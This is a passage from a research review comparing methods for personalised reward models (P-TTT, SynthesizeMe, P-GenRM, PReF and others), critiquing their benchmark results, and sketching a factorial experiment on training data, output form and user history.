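With the Qwen model, P-TTT beats the prompt method by 22 points on UF-P-2, 10 on PersonalLLM and 3.5 on UF-P-4. MRM also achieves much of the gain on UF-P-2.

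The accuracy on new questions is stronger evidence for P-TTT than its flip rate, because the method's design almost guarantees a high flip rate. The history can affect the score only through the differences between chosen and rejected answers, which change sign when the labels are swapped. An ablation also shows that the labels matter. Replacing the preference objective with next-word prediction reduced accuracy on UF-P-2 to 50.1%, the same as without any user information.

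These models are small, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the task is easier than predicting real people's choices. In UF-P-2, the model only has to recognise which of two users made the choices, and it saw both users in training. Because the users are constructed, noise in their choices doesn't limit accuracy either. If the four past pairs were always enough to tell the two users apart, a perfect model would score 100%, about 25 points more than P-TTT.

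PersonalLLM is a harder test because half of its 2,000 test questions come from 20 users who were not in the training data. Wang and colleagues report only the accuracy for both halves combined, which does not show how well P-TTT works for new users.

### When the user's code stops changing

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used label reversal to diagnose and then train a different kind of personalised model. They started from VPL, which uses two networks. The first, the encoder, takes a user's past choices and outputs the mean μ and variance of a distribution, from which the model draws a short numerical code. The second uses that code to score answers.

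Kim and Kim created a fictitious user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every past pair. On a toy dataset about pets, the encoder of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to give the real and fictitious users codes with opposite means (μ_swap ≈ −μ). With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two means became identical, and the code contained no information about the user, a failure called posterior collapse. They suggest that a powerful scoring network can predict most choices from the answers alone and so learns to ignore the code.

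Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. Its main term is

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap))

where cos is 1 if the two means point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The term is therefore 1 when the means are identical and 0 when they are opposite. A second term keeps the variance the same for both users, since swapping the labels should change what the user likes but not how certain the model is. The method also changes how the model transforms the code and how strongly the code affects the score.

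With the 8-billion-parameter model, swap-guided learning raised accuracy on the pets data from 75.3% to 100%. On the harder datasets, the gains over a user-blind model were small, from 62.6% to 63.7% on UF-P-2 and from 57.4% to 62.2% on UF-P-4. Ordinary VPL matched the user-blind model on both. On UF-P-2, about 91% of the numbers in VPL's code still varied between users, so a code can differ between users without improving predictions.

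These figures are not comparable with Wang and colleagues', even though the datasets have the same names. On UF-P-2, Kim and Kim's user-blind model scores about 62% and Wang and colleagues' scores about 50%, so the two studies must have used different selections of pairs. Wang and colleagues also tested swap-guided learning on their own version of the data with the smaller models, and it scored 52.7% and 50.6%.

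### Larger models with the choices in the prompt

A model with 0.5 billion parameters may be too small to learn a preference from four examples. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* that larger models also have this problem. In their test, the history in the prompt determined which of two answers was preferred. Off-the-shelf language models struggled to infer the preference, while fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better. The researchers call fine-tuning almost necessary, which supports some specialised training for this task.

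Fine-tuning also helped in an earlier test of this kind. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) used pairs in which the preferred answer reverses when a written description of the context changes. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama3-70B and GPT-4 Turbo. However, a written description is easier for a model to use than a user's past choices.

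Outside personalisation, some recent large models do respond strongly to labels in their prompts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models three past cases with a new request and changed only the recorded decisions. Switching all three from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 points. The switch still raised it by 21.8 points when the instructions warned that past decisions might be wrong and told the model to decide by the written criteria. Four of the seven models tested shifted their decisions towards the recorded ones.

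This suggests that the low flip rates of Wang and colleagues' models may not carry over to much larger ones. But a model can follow an "approve" label by repeating it. To follow Ruth's choices, it has to infer from them that she likes short answers and then identify the shorter of two new ones. A model could pass the approval test and still fail to follow Ruth's choices.

### Another person's history

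With real people, the user swap is easier to run than label reversal because it doesn't require knowing what Ruth's exact opposite would choose. But the swap may change more than the preferences.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this effect by having the language model Qwen2.5-3B sort news articles into 15 categories, given a history of six earlier articles from the same user. A small trained add-on feeds the history to the model.

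| History | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 |
| A similar user's | 75.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2 |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1 |

Swapping in a random user's history lowers the score by 10.1 points, but this gap overstates personalisation. The user's own history adds only 2.3 points over a model trained without any, and the rest of the gap is harm done by a misleading history. When the researchers replaced the six articles with just their category labels, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original, so most of the gap seems to come from topics.

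For users absent from training, using their own history instead of a similar user's raised the score by only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Sorting news differs from judging answers, but the choice of control matters for both. Salemi and Zamani's results need the same caution, because using another user's history in their tests did worse than using no history.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, ran a user swap that largely avoids the problem of topics, because they assigned the conversations instead of letting people choose them. Their 32 trained annotators judged pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also choose "neutral". Four large models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then predicted each person's judgments from one to eight examples.

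The models were right 51.5% of the time on helpfulness when given the person's own examples, and 47.1% when given other annotators' examples. On harmlessness, the figures were 47.7% and 45.0%. He and colleagues argue that the advantage reflects genuine personalisation because it is negligible with one example and grows with more. The harmlessness results fit this pattern, with the advantage rising from −0.2 points with one example to 4.1 with eight. On helpfulness, however, the advantage is already 4.0 points with one example and 4.2 with eight, and a single choice should not reveal that much about a person's taste.

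The examples may mainly show the models how often a person chooses "neutral". The annotators chose it in 44% of harmlessness judgments, while the models without examples chose it in only 1 to 2%. Always predicting each person's most common label would be right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, and the models did not do significantly better on either. A large model can therefore pass the user-swap check by learning how a person uses the rating scale, without learning which answers that person likes.

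## Specialised and general models compared on equal terms

A reward model that responds to Ruth's choices may still be no better than a simpler alternative. Llama-3.1-70B matched PersRM-R1 on personal style without training for the task, and no fine-tuned personalised model beat the best general-purpose one on Personalized RewardBench. To measure what specialised training adds, researchers have to keep the data and user information fixed and compare the personalised reward model with three alternatives.

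A pooled reward model learns from the same pairs without any record of who made each choice. Every model trained on Chatbot Arena votes learns what visitors to that site tend to like, so only a personalised model's lead over the pooled model reflects knowledge of a particular person. A general language model with Ruth's history in its prompt has the same information but no specialised training, so comparing it with the personalised model shows how much that training helps. The last alternative replaces the reward model with plain in-context learning, in which developers put Ruth's past choices into the policy model's prompt and let it write for her directly. If that works as well, a personalised reward model is unnecessary.

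### A persona written from past choices

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues tested on their filtered data, turns a user's past choices into a prompt:

1. A language model reads a past question and its two answers without the label, guesses which one the user chose and explains the guess. The method discards the explanations behind wrong guesses. It runs ten such trials on random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the batch of explanations that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user.
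2. The model writes a persona from the surviving explanations.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model goes through the pairs again to find the most informative examples. The final prompt contains these examples and the persona.

A choice does not show why the user made it, so it is important to check an explanation against the user's other choices. But the median Chatbot Arena user in this data has only seven pairs. If two are held out for checking, an explanation that does no better than chance will predict both correctly a quarter of the time.

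The personas contain some information about individual users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether personas matched these statements. Personas from the 70-billion-parameter model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's 46 to 47% of the time.

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

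| Model | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Prompted judge, persona and examples | 61.6 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, persona and examples | 69.7 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

The persona and examples raise prompted judges' accuracy by 5 to 8 points on Chatbot Arena and by about 2.5 on PRISM. The paper's headline gain of 4.4 points is measured against a judge given a running list of facts about the user, similar to ChatGPT's memory. Ryan and colleagues also tested fine-tuned reward models of three sizes on both datasets. Adding the persona and examples produced slight gains in three of these six settings, all within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average across the six.

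The pooled model beats every prompted Llama judge by more than 5 points and also beats GPO, VPL and PAL, three personalised methods that score between 54 and 61%. Neither comparison is quite fair. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, and when judges split three to two, on average only about half of them can be right. Prompted judges therefore score near 50% partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. The pooled model also trained on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 pairs for Chatbot Arena and 43,500 for PRISM, while the three personalised methods apparently had only the filtered training users, 23 for Chatbot Arena and 280 for PRISM.

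The fine-tuned model with personas was also at a disadvantage. Most Chatbot Arena users had too few pairs for a persona, so only 18% of its training examples from that site included one. When few training examples include a persona, a model is less likely to learn to use one.

Newer general models narrow the gap on one dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% on Chatbot Arena with no user information, about the same as the pooled 8-billion-parameter model, and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe's prompt. Ryan and colleagues suspect Google tuned it on the published votes. On PRISM, Gemini scored 56.5% without the prompt and 57.8% with it.

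### Criteria for each question

The same person may want a short answer while driving and a long one at home. *P-GenRM* therefore writes a new persona for each question. The model takes the question and a random sample of the user's past preference pairs as input, describes what the user probably wants in this situation, lists weighted criteria, and scores each answer by them.

Training begins with evaluations that OpenAI's o3 wrote from users' histories and stated preferences, filtered by rejection sampling. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model gets only the history and has to infer what the user would have stated. Its reward is

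0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correct

where "correct" is 1 if the chosen answer scored higher and 0 otherwise, and "coverage" is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the user's stated preferences. A correct verdict with coverage of 0.4 earns 1.2, and a wrong one with coverage of 0.9 earns 0.45. A last stage drops the coverage term and raises the share of difficult pairs.

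Extra computation when the model is used improves the results further. The model evaluates an answer m times from the user's own history and n times from the histories of similar users, whom it finds by sorting users into 50 clusters. It then adds the averages of the two sets of scores. The table shows accuracy on Ryan and colleagues' two datasets. The Llama-based models have 8 billion parameters.

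| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| o3, no user information | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| o3, user's history and P-GenRM's instructions | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 similar-user evaluations | 75.9 | 68.1 |

*P-GenRM* reports in its abstract an average gain of 2.31%, with about 3% more from extra computation. The 2.31% is the average lead over the fine-tuned SynthesizeMe model across both datasets and two model sizes. The average lead over the pooled model is 3.1 points.

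This is the best evidence so far that a specialised model can beat a pooled one on real people's choices, but the two models differ in several ways. P-GenRM writes out its reasoning and learned from o3's evaluations, while the pooled model outputs only a score and did not learn from those evaluations. The paper does not report a version of P-GenRM with the same training but no user history, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the history. A related test suggests that the history does matter, because accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM when the model scored answers using only the histories of eight similar users.

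Given the same kind of information and instructions, o3 trails P-GenRM by only 3.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 on PRISM, each about one and a half standard errors. P-GenRM's lead is much clearer when it makes 24 evaluations per answer, but o3 made only one. Most of the benefit of extra evaluations seems to come from averaging out the noise in single ones, since 32 evaluations based on the user's own history reached 75.6% and 67.7% without data from similar users. Averaging would probably help o3 too.

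On a 15% sample of the PRISM data, o3's accuracy was 62.4% with no user information, 64.0% with an inferred persona, and 66.2% when it also had the participant's instructions to the chatbot and ratings of what mattered to them. Even with people's own descriptions of what they want, accuracy rose by less than 4 points, perhaps because a statement such as "be truthful" rarely helps to predict which of two particular answers someone will prefer.

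A further test, on LaMP-QA, is too coarse to support the claim that P-GenRM generalises better than much larger models. The test correlates each reward model's ranking of answers from six language models with a reference ranking. P-GenRM averages 0.638 and Qwen3-235B 0.619. Each subject area seems to provide only one ranking per reward model, because every reported correlation is a value that a single ranking of six items can produce, such as 0.600 or 0.657. P-GenRM is ahead by the smallest possible difference in two areas and behind by the same amount in the third.

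Seo and Lee (2026), in *P-Check*, also write criteria for each question, but they train a separate checklist generator that works with different reward models. Training gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers a user chose from the ones they rejected. If both answers in Ruth's pairs were usually correct, "Is the answer correct?" would get little weight for her. "Is it under three sentences?" would get a lot. They report higher accuracy and better personalised writing.

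### When users disagree more

Dong and colleagues, who measured how often a majority vote matches each user's choice, also trained reward models on the same three datasets. Personalisation helped more where users disagreed more. Nearly all methods did about equally well on the Reddit summaries, where users mostly agreed, but the gap between methods reached 36% on P-SOUPS, where the simulated users had opposing preferences.

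A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, but personalised reward modelling, which also learns from other users, did up to 6% better. These results depend on far more data than most people will provide. P-SOUPS has about 53,000 samples for six users, while the median PRISM user in Ryan and colleagues' data has 22 pairs. The general baseline, a 7-billion-parameter language model with three of the user's past pairs in its prompt, was also weak by current standards and scored close to chance throughout.

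Averages can hide which users benefit. In the Personal-LLM dataset, the majority vote matched one simulated user's choices only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences, but the pooled model did not. Personalised reward modelling captured them only in part, presumably because it still draws on the majority's preferences.

Personalising a reward model can also damage its other abilities. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model with good safety and reasoning scores for individual users. Fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries barely changed its RewardBench scores, but fine-tuning on the two simulated datasets lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. A model fine-tuned to Ruth's taste for brevity could start to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Testers should therefore measure correctness and safety again after personalising, as well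 as fit to the user. The harm appeared only with simulated users, so it is unclear how often it would happen with real ones.

### Six methods against a pooled model

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) retrained several published methods under the same conditions. LoRE and PReF score an answer with a weighted sum of shared reward functions and learn separate weights for each user. MPU, a simple baseline, gives each user a small neural network, and MPU-Avg is a variant of MPU. The table shows accuracy in per cent for users who were absent from the main training, though each method could adapt to them using some of their choices.

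| Method | Summaries | PRISM, one pair per user | PRISM, all test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0 | 70.7 | 62.5 |
| LoRE | 82.6 | 66.0 | 56.5 |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8 | 60.4 | 49.1 |
| MPU | 76.8 | 52.8 | 49.7 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 68.4 | 60.3 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 74.3 | 62.7 |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7 | 77.9 | 64.5 |

On the summaries, where users hold one of two opposed style preferences, PAL and LoRE beat the pooled model by 9 to 13 points, but on PRISM the pooled model beats every personalised one. This fits Dong and colleagues' findings, and it also fits the amount of data available for each user. For the summaries, each of the ten training users had about 2,100 choices and each new user had 100, enough to tell which of the two styles that person likes. On PRISM, each training user had 22 choices and each new user had 14 or 15, spread over many topics and kinds of preference.

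The pooled model's lead on PRISM is much smaller than the main results suggest. To save computation, Rezk and colleagues tested only one pair from each of 139 users, which gives a margin of error of 7 points. When all test pairs are included, in the appendix, the lead over the best personalised method shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.8. Every method also scores lower, so the single pairs must have been unusually easy. The full results show that the personalised methods bring no measurable improvement on PRISM, but they don't show that pooling is better.

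Some earlier successes came from different data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) introduced PReF and reported large gains on PRISM. But their method needs many users to judge the same pair of answers, which almost never happens in the original data, so they had a language model play the participants and label each pair 50 times. Rezk and colleagues used the participants' real choices. They also report that LoRE's published code does not reproduce its PRISM results, because of errors in preparing the data. Their own test has limits too, because its reward models have at most 0.5 billion parameters and they had to change PReF's design so that it could score one answer at a time.

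### Guiding the policy model

Choosing between two finished answers is only a means to better answers. Training a separate policy model for every user would be too expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model steers a shared policy model as it writes. At each step, the system takes the policy model's most likely next tokens and picks the token v with the highest

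log π(v | prompt, text so far) + λ × r(prompt, text so far + v | user)

Here π is the probability that the policy model gives to the token, and λ sets the strength of the reward model's influence. To test whether this combined score still reflects the user's preferences, the researchers summed it over the tokens of each finished answer and checked whether the preferred answer scored higher. They call the result policy accuracy.

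On the summaries, LoRE's accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% to 81%. MPU's fell from 76.8% to between 50 and 55%, and the pooled model's from 73.7% to about 60%. The policy model's own probabilities, without a reward model, gave 62 to 65%, so for most methods the reward model made the ranking worse.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings of methods agree, as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the summaries, τ between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the policy model. This means the method with the higher reward accuracy also had the higher policy accuracy in only 54 to 66% of pairs, which is little help in choosing a method. The estimate is rough because there were only eight methods, and τ would have a standard error of 0.29 if their order were random.

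Much of this may be because a reward model learns from finished answers, but guided decoding uses it to score fragments. Ruth's one-liner and Tomas's explanation might both begin "Water boils at a lower temperature because", and nothing in those words shows which answer will be short. GenARM, a pooled model that learns to score token by token, was designed to avoid this problem, but it did not do better in these tests. Best-of-N selection scores only finished answers, so the results for guided decoding may not apply to it. Rezk and colleagues did not test it because it is slow.

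### Retrieved examples and real titles

To compare the text itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred title is the author's own, and the rejected one is the real title of another paper with a similar abstract. In an early version, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but simple classifiers could pick the preferred title by recognising machine-written text, without learning anything about preference. The PersRM-R1 pairs may have the same weakness.

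Human-written titles remove that shortcut but leave another, because a title from a different paper usually fits the abstract less well, and anyone can notice this without knowing the author. The pooled reward model scores 85.0% on these pairs. Only a variant of LoRE matches it, and the other personalised methods score between 44 and 67%. The pairs therefore seem to measure a title's fit to its paper more than its fit to its author.

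In the main test, a policy model writes the title, and ROUGE-1 scores it by the words it shares with the real one. Suppose the real title is "Why Water Boils Sooner in the Mountains" and the model writes "Water Boils Sooner at Altitude". The titles share three words, out of seven in the real title and five in the model's. ROUGE-1, in its usual form, is then 2 × 3 / (5 + 7), or 50%. The table gives scores by the size of the policy model. The in-context versions have eight examples from the same author in the prompt.

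| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by best personalised reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Random examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Most similar examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

For a policy model with 7 billion parameters, retrieving the author's most similar examples and putting them in the prompt beats the best reward method by about 3 points. Small policy models benefit more from a reward model, presumably because they are poor at learning from examples in a prompt. Rezk and colleagues recommend in-context learning for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

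The recommendation is sensible because the method is also the simplest, but the comparison was uneven. A 7-billion-parameter model was given the examples, while a reward model with only 0.5 billion parameters had to learn the author's taste. A reward model as large as the policy model might do better. Some of the gain from the examples may also be unrelated to the author's taste. Eight titles by anyone would show the model how long a title should be, and an author's most similar papers probably share technical terms with the new one. A test using examples from a different author on the same topic would have separated these effects from the author's taste.

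Rezk and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not predict output quality, because reward models 20 points apart in accuracy led to almost identical titles. At 7 billion parameters, the pooled model and two personalised ones score 45.96, 45.97 and 45.92, and the scores are just as close at the other sizes. Scores this similar suggest that the reward models hardly affected the text and that the small gain over using no user information came from the decoding procedure. In that case, the experiment is weak evidence about what a more accurate reward model could do if it had more influence on the text.

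Comparing generated titles with real ones avoids a circular test used in earlier work, in which the reward model that guides the writing also scores the result. At 7 billion parameters, GenARM scored its own guided titles above unguided ones in 99.8% of cases, although the guided titles shared slightly fewer words with the real titles.

However, a paper's real title may not be the one its author would choose, because co-authors, editors and the habits of a field also shape titles. An author might gladly accept a title that shares no words with the real one, just as most of the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues preferred an AI's paragraph to their own. A high ROUGE-1 score is good evidence that a model can imitate an author, but much weaker evidence that the author would like the result.

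### Asking the users

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. PReF treats taste as Ruth and Tomas's weights for brevity and depth did earlier, with learned reward functions φ₁ to φ_J in place of the two qualities:

r(x, y | user) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

Developers learn the functions once from many users. For a new user, the system then estimates only a few weights λ from that person's choices, using logistic regression. It can also choose which pairs to show. If Ruth has already picked several short answers over long ones, another such pair would add little information, so the system looks for a pair on which plausible weights still predict different choices. In simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way were more informative than 40 random ones.

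Each volunteer made 30 choices. The system learned from the first 15, and the other 15 compared an answer from GPT-4o with a version personalised using the learned weights. The volunteers did not know the task had two parts. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57–77%). The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, so it seems to allow for differences between volunteers.

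This is better evidence than matching an old text, because the volunteers judged answers meant for them. It also shows that reward functions learned entirely from simulated users can be useful for real ones. But the default GPT-4o had no information about the volunteers, so the result does not show that a reward model was necessary. A fair comparison would have given GPT-4o the same 15 choices in its prompt. A second control would give each volunteer an answer based on someone else's weights. If most of the volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, for example, answers based on any volunteer's weights would have pleased most of the others.

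Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with prompts on PRISM. Answers based on the participants' own written instructions beat ordinary answers 62% of the time, while PReF's did so 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. However, a language model stood in for the participants, both making the choices and judging the answers. PReF could therefore learn the model's tendencies, whereas the written instructions came from the real participants.

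### Choosing among more candidates

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, found that a larger N in best-of-N selection can make the result worse, even though it should give the reward model more good answers to choose from. They had a policy model write up to 30 versions of a text, such as a news headline or a product review, and scored each by its word overlap with what the user had written. A reward model then chose one version without seeing the user's text.

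How much selection helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true ones. If true scores have mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected true score of the selected version is roughly

μ + ρ × s × c√(ln N)

where c is a constant. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 16 versions is then about 8.8 points above average. A reward model with a correlation of 0.2 gains only 0.2 × 8.8, or 1.8 points, and one with a correlation of −0.2 loses 1.8. With a negative correlation, more candidates mean a larger loss.

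Zhang and He traced the failures to two causes. For some users, a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything, so its choice is close to random. This tends to happen when a user's training scores vary little. For some prompts, the correlation is negative. If α is the share of users with the first problem and β the share of the remaining prompts with the second, the correlation that matters for the whole population is

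(1 − α) × [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|]

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on good and bad prompts. Separate reward models for each user had α = 0.15 and β = 0.25 on average over five tasks. With illustrative values of 0.5 for ρ₊ and −0.3 for ρ₋, the result would be 0.85 × (0.375 − 0.075), or about 0.26, half of what the good prompts alone would suggest. An average correlation can therefore look acceptable while selection fails for particular users.

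Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a variance σ² as well as a score m. For a true score t, the main part of the loss is

½ log σ² + (t − m)² / 2σ²

A high predicted variance reduces the effect of an example that the model cannot fit, and the first term stops the model from predicting a high variance everywhere. On average, α fell to 0 and β to 0.06. The table shows word overlap (0 to 100) after selection from 30 versions. The policy model's prompt contained a persona and examples of the user's writing.

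| Selection | Headlines | Paper titles | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.6 | 58.4 | 25.9 |
| Pooled reward model | 31.6 | 56.3 | 26.3 |
| Separate model for each user | 46.0 | 60.0 | 27.8 |
| Separate model with variance | 53.1 | 64.7 | 33.7 |
| Best possible | 59.4 | 68.9 | 35.2 |

The pooled model does worse than random selection on headlines and paper titles, while the personal models with a variance output recover 60 to 84% of the possible gain. These gains come on top of a prompt that already describes the user, so in-context learning and a personalised reward model can work together. But the comparison is incomplete because Zhang and He did not give a pooled model the variance output. When the policy model's prompt contained only examples, separate models without that output had an effective correlation of 0.19, against 0.20 for the pooled model, so personal training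 brought no advantage in that setting. The tests also used only 20 or 30 people per task, all with unusually long histories, and did not include new users.

General language models did badly as judges of the headlines. Qwen3-4B, with a persona in its prompt, agreed with the word-overlap ranking on 49.9% of pairs, and the judgments of a larger GPT model given the user's history had a correlation of only 0.10 with the word-overlap scores. Zhang and He conclude that general models cannot capture a user's style from limited history. But their reward models had trained on word-overlap scores, while the general models had to judge style without being told that word overlap was the measure. A headline can suit its author and still share few words with the published one, so a good judge of taste could also score close to chance on this test.

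## An experiment that would settle the question

Li and colleagues attribute low scores to training data and architecture, but a model that lacks information about the user would also score low. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one thing at a time on a single base model and test the results on real people's choices. Several groups have done part of this, but nobody seems to have done all of it.

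### Changing only the training data

*S2J* (2025) tests the premise about mathematics most directly. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a generative reward model, adding one kind of training pair at a time while keeping the method fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two parts of PPE, a benchmark for reward models.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 60.4 |
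| Mathematics | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics and other checkable questions | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Both of these and human preferences | 65.5 | 64.3 |

Training on mathematics alone made the model 5.7 points worse at predicting human preferences, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' premise. But adding verifiable pairs from other subjects reversed almost all of the decline. The decline therefore seems to come from training on a single subject, not from training on verifiable pairs.

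The loss is also uncertain because the researchers used at most 512 pairs from any subset of a benchmark. If the preference part counts as one subset, the margin of error on a difference between two scores is about 6 points, or somewhat less because the models judged the same pairs. The model also had no information about users, so the test covers only shared taste.

*S2J* also has results for the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, whose creative writing scores were in dispute. Their starting models were about equally good at predicting human preferences, with the chat model scoring 60.4% and the reasoning model 59.8%. After RM-R1's training, the chat version scored 65.2% and the reasoning version 53.5%. The gap appeared only during reward training, which fits the explanation that the chat version gained from its worked examples of judging. The reasoning version's mathematical background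 may still have affected what it learned from its training pairs.

Tao and colleagues instead added their persona pairs to ordinary ones. The gain on hard user-specific questions was small for all three of their base models (2.1 to 3.7 points) and may not come from the personas, since the larger set had almost four times as many pairs.

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) varied what a model learned before it specialised. They trained LLaMA-7B to prefer answers suited to one of four fields, such as business or entertainment, using answers that ChatGPT wrote for each field. Average accuracy was 77.9% without any earlier preference training and 83.1% when the model had first trained on general preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the general data helped it learn specialised preferences. They did not test training on mathematics first, and the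 preferences belonged to fields rather than individual people.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the source of the prompts and the method of scoring answers, although it trained policy models rather than reward models. Every run used 5,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after training on mathematics with an automatic checker. It reached 34.3% with the same prompts and a reward model, and 61.2% with chat prompts and a reward model. Part of each rise probably reflects a base model learning to answer questions at all. Still, training on mathematics raised the chat score, though by less than training on chat prompts did.

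### Changing the output and the user information

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full experiment. The researchers built several reward models on one base model, Hunyuan-3, and tested them on 800 pairs of answers from the logs of a Chinese chatbot. Some training pairs came from users who chose between two answers. Others came from users who asked for a new answer, which the researchers assumed was better than the first.

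| Judge | Learned from | User profile | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose reward model | mixed data | no | 57.4 |
| Scalar | requests for a new answer | no | 59.5 |
| Scalar | choices between two answers | no | 61.4 |
| Generative | requests for a new answer | no | 76.9 |
| Generative | requests for a new answer | yes | 81.9 |
| Best prompted model (Kimi-K3) | no reward training | yes | 67.1 |

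Changing the data moved the scalar model's result by about 2 points, while switching from a scalar to a generative model added 17. This seems to strongly support the premise about architecture, but the generative model also read both answers together, whereas the scalar model scored each one alone. That difference mattered a great deal in Jia and colleagues' tests. A chatbot's second attempts may also have recognisable features that are easier to spot next to the first attempt.

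The profile, which records facts such as age group, region and how often someone uses AI, raised accuracy by 5 points. All of the gain came from pairs that differed in style or in how well they fit long-term preferences. Accuracy changed by 0.1 points when the profile was empty and by 7.3 points when every fact in it was reversed, so the model used the profile's content.

Hong and colleagues' specialised model beats the best prompted model by 15 points when both have the profile and by 11.6 points when neither does. Most of its advantage therefore comes from learning what this chatbot's users like in general. The researchers also compare it with ten paid annotators, who scored 82.7%, but those annotators were not the users, so their score is not a noise ceiling.

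### The design

The full experiment starts from one open model with, say, 8 billion parameters and varies three factors.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Training pairs, 5,000 in each set | verifiable, general preference, personal |
| Output | a number, a written verdict |
| User information at test time | none, the user's own, another user's |

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations.

The general and personal sets contain the same prompts and answers. A thousand people judge 25 pairs each, and five people judge each pair. The general set labels each pair with the majority's choice, and the personal set labels it with the choice of one identified person. If Ruth is that person and the other four outvote her, the two sets have opposite labels for the pair. The verifiable set consists of mathematics questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Given the *S2J* results, a fourth set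 of checkable questions from other subjects would be useful.

Both kinds of model receive the two answers together, in both orders. The scalar version returns one number for the pair, positive if it rates the first answer higher and negative if it rates the second higher. The two versions then differ only in the form of their verdict, unlike the models Hong and colleagues compared.

The user information is a history of ten past choices. Everyone judges the same ten pairs, so Ruth's and Tomas's histories contain the same text and differ only in the labels. Swapping their histories therefore changes only the preferences, whereas the swaps that Romanova and colleagues tested also changed the topics.

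Their results also show that the "none" setting needs separately trained models. When they hid the history from a model trained to use one, the history seemed to add 4.8 points, compared with 2.3 when they trained a separate model without it. The experiment therefore needs twelve models, six trained with histories and six without. Three random seeds for each would make 36 training runs.

Models also need training in how to use histories, since Ma and colleagues found that unfamiliar user information lowered accuracy. Verifiable pairs cannot provide this training, because the right answer to a mathematics question is the same whatever Ruth chose in the past. A model trained on such pairs with histories attached learns to ignore the histories. The researchers would therefore finish every model's training with the same 500 extra personal pairs, leaving out the histories for the six models trained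 without them. They would report accuracy before and after this step.

The researchers also test whether a specialised model is still necessary when a stronger general one is available. They repeat the general and personal training on larger models from the same family. They then give a current frontier model the same histories and instructions and have it judge each pair in both orders.

### The people and the pairs

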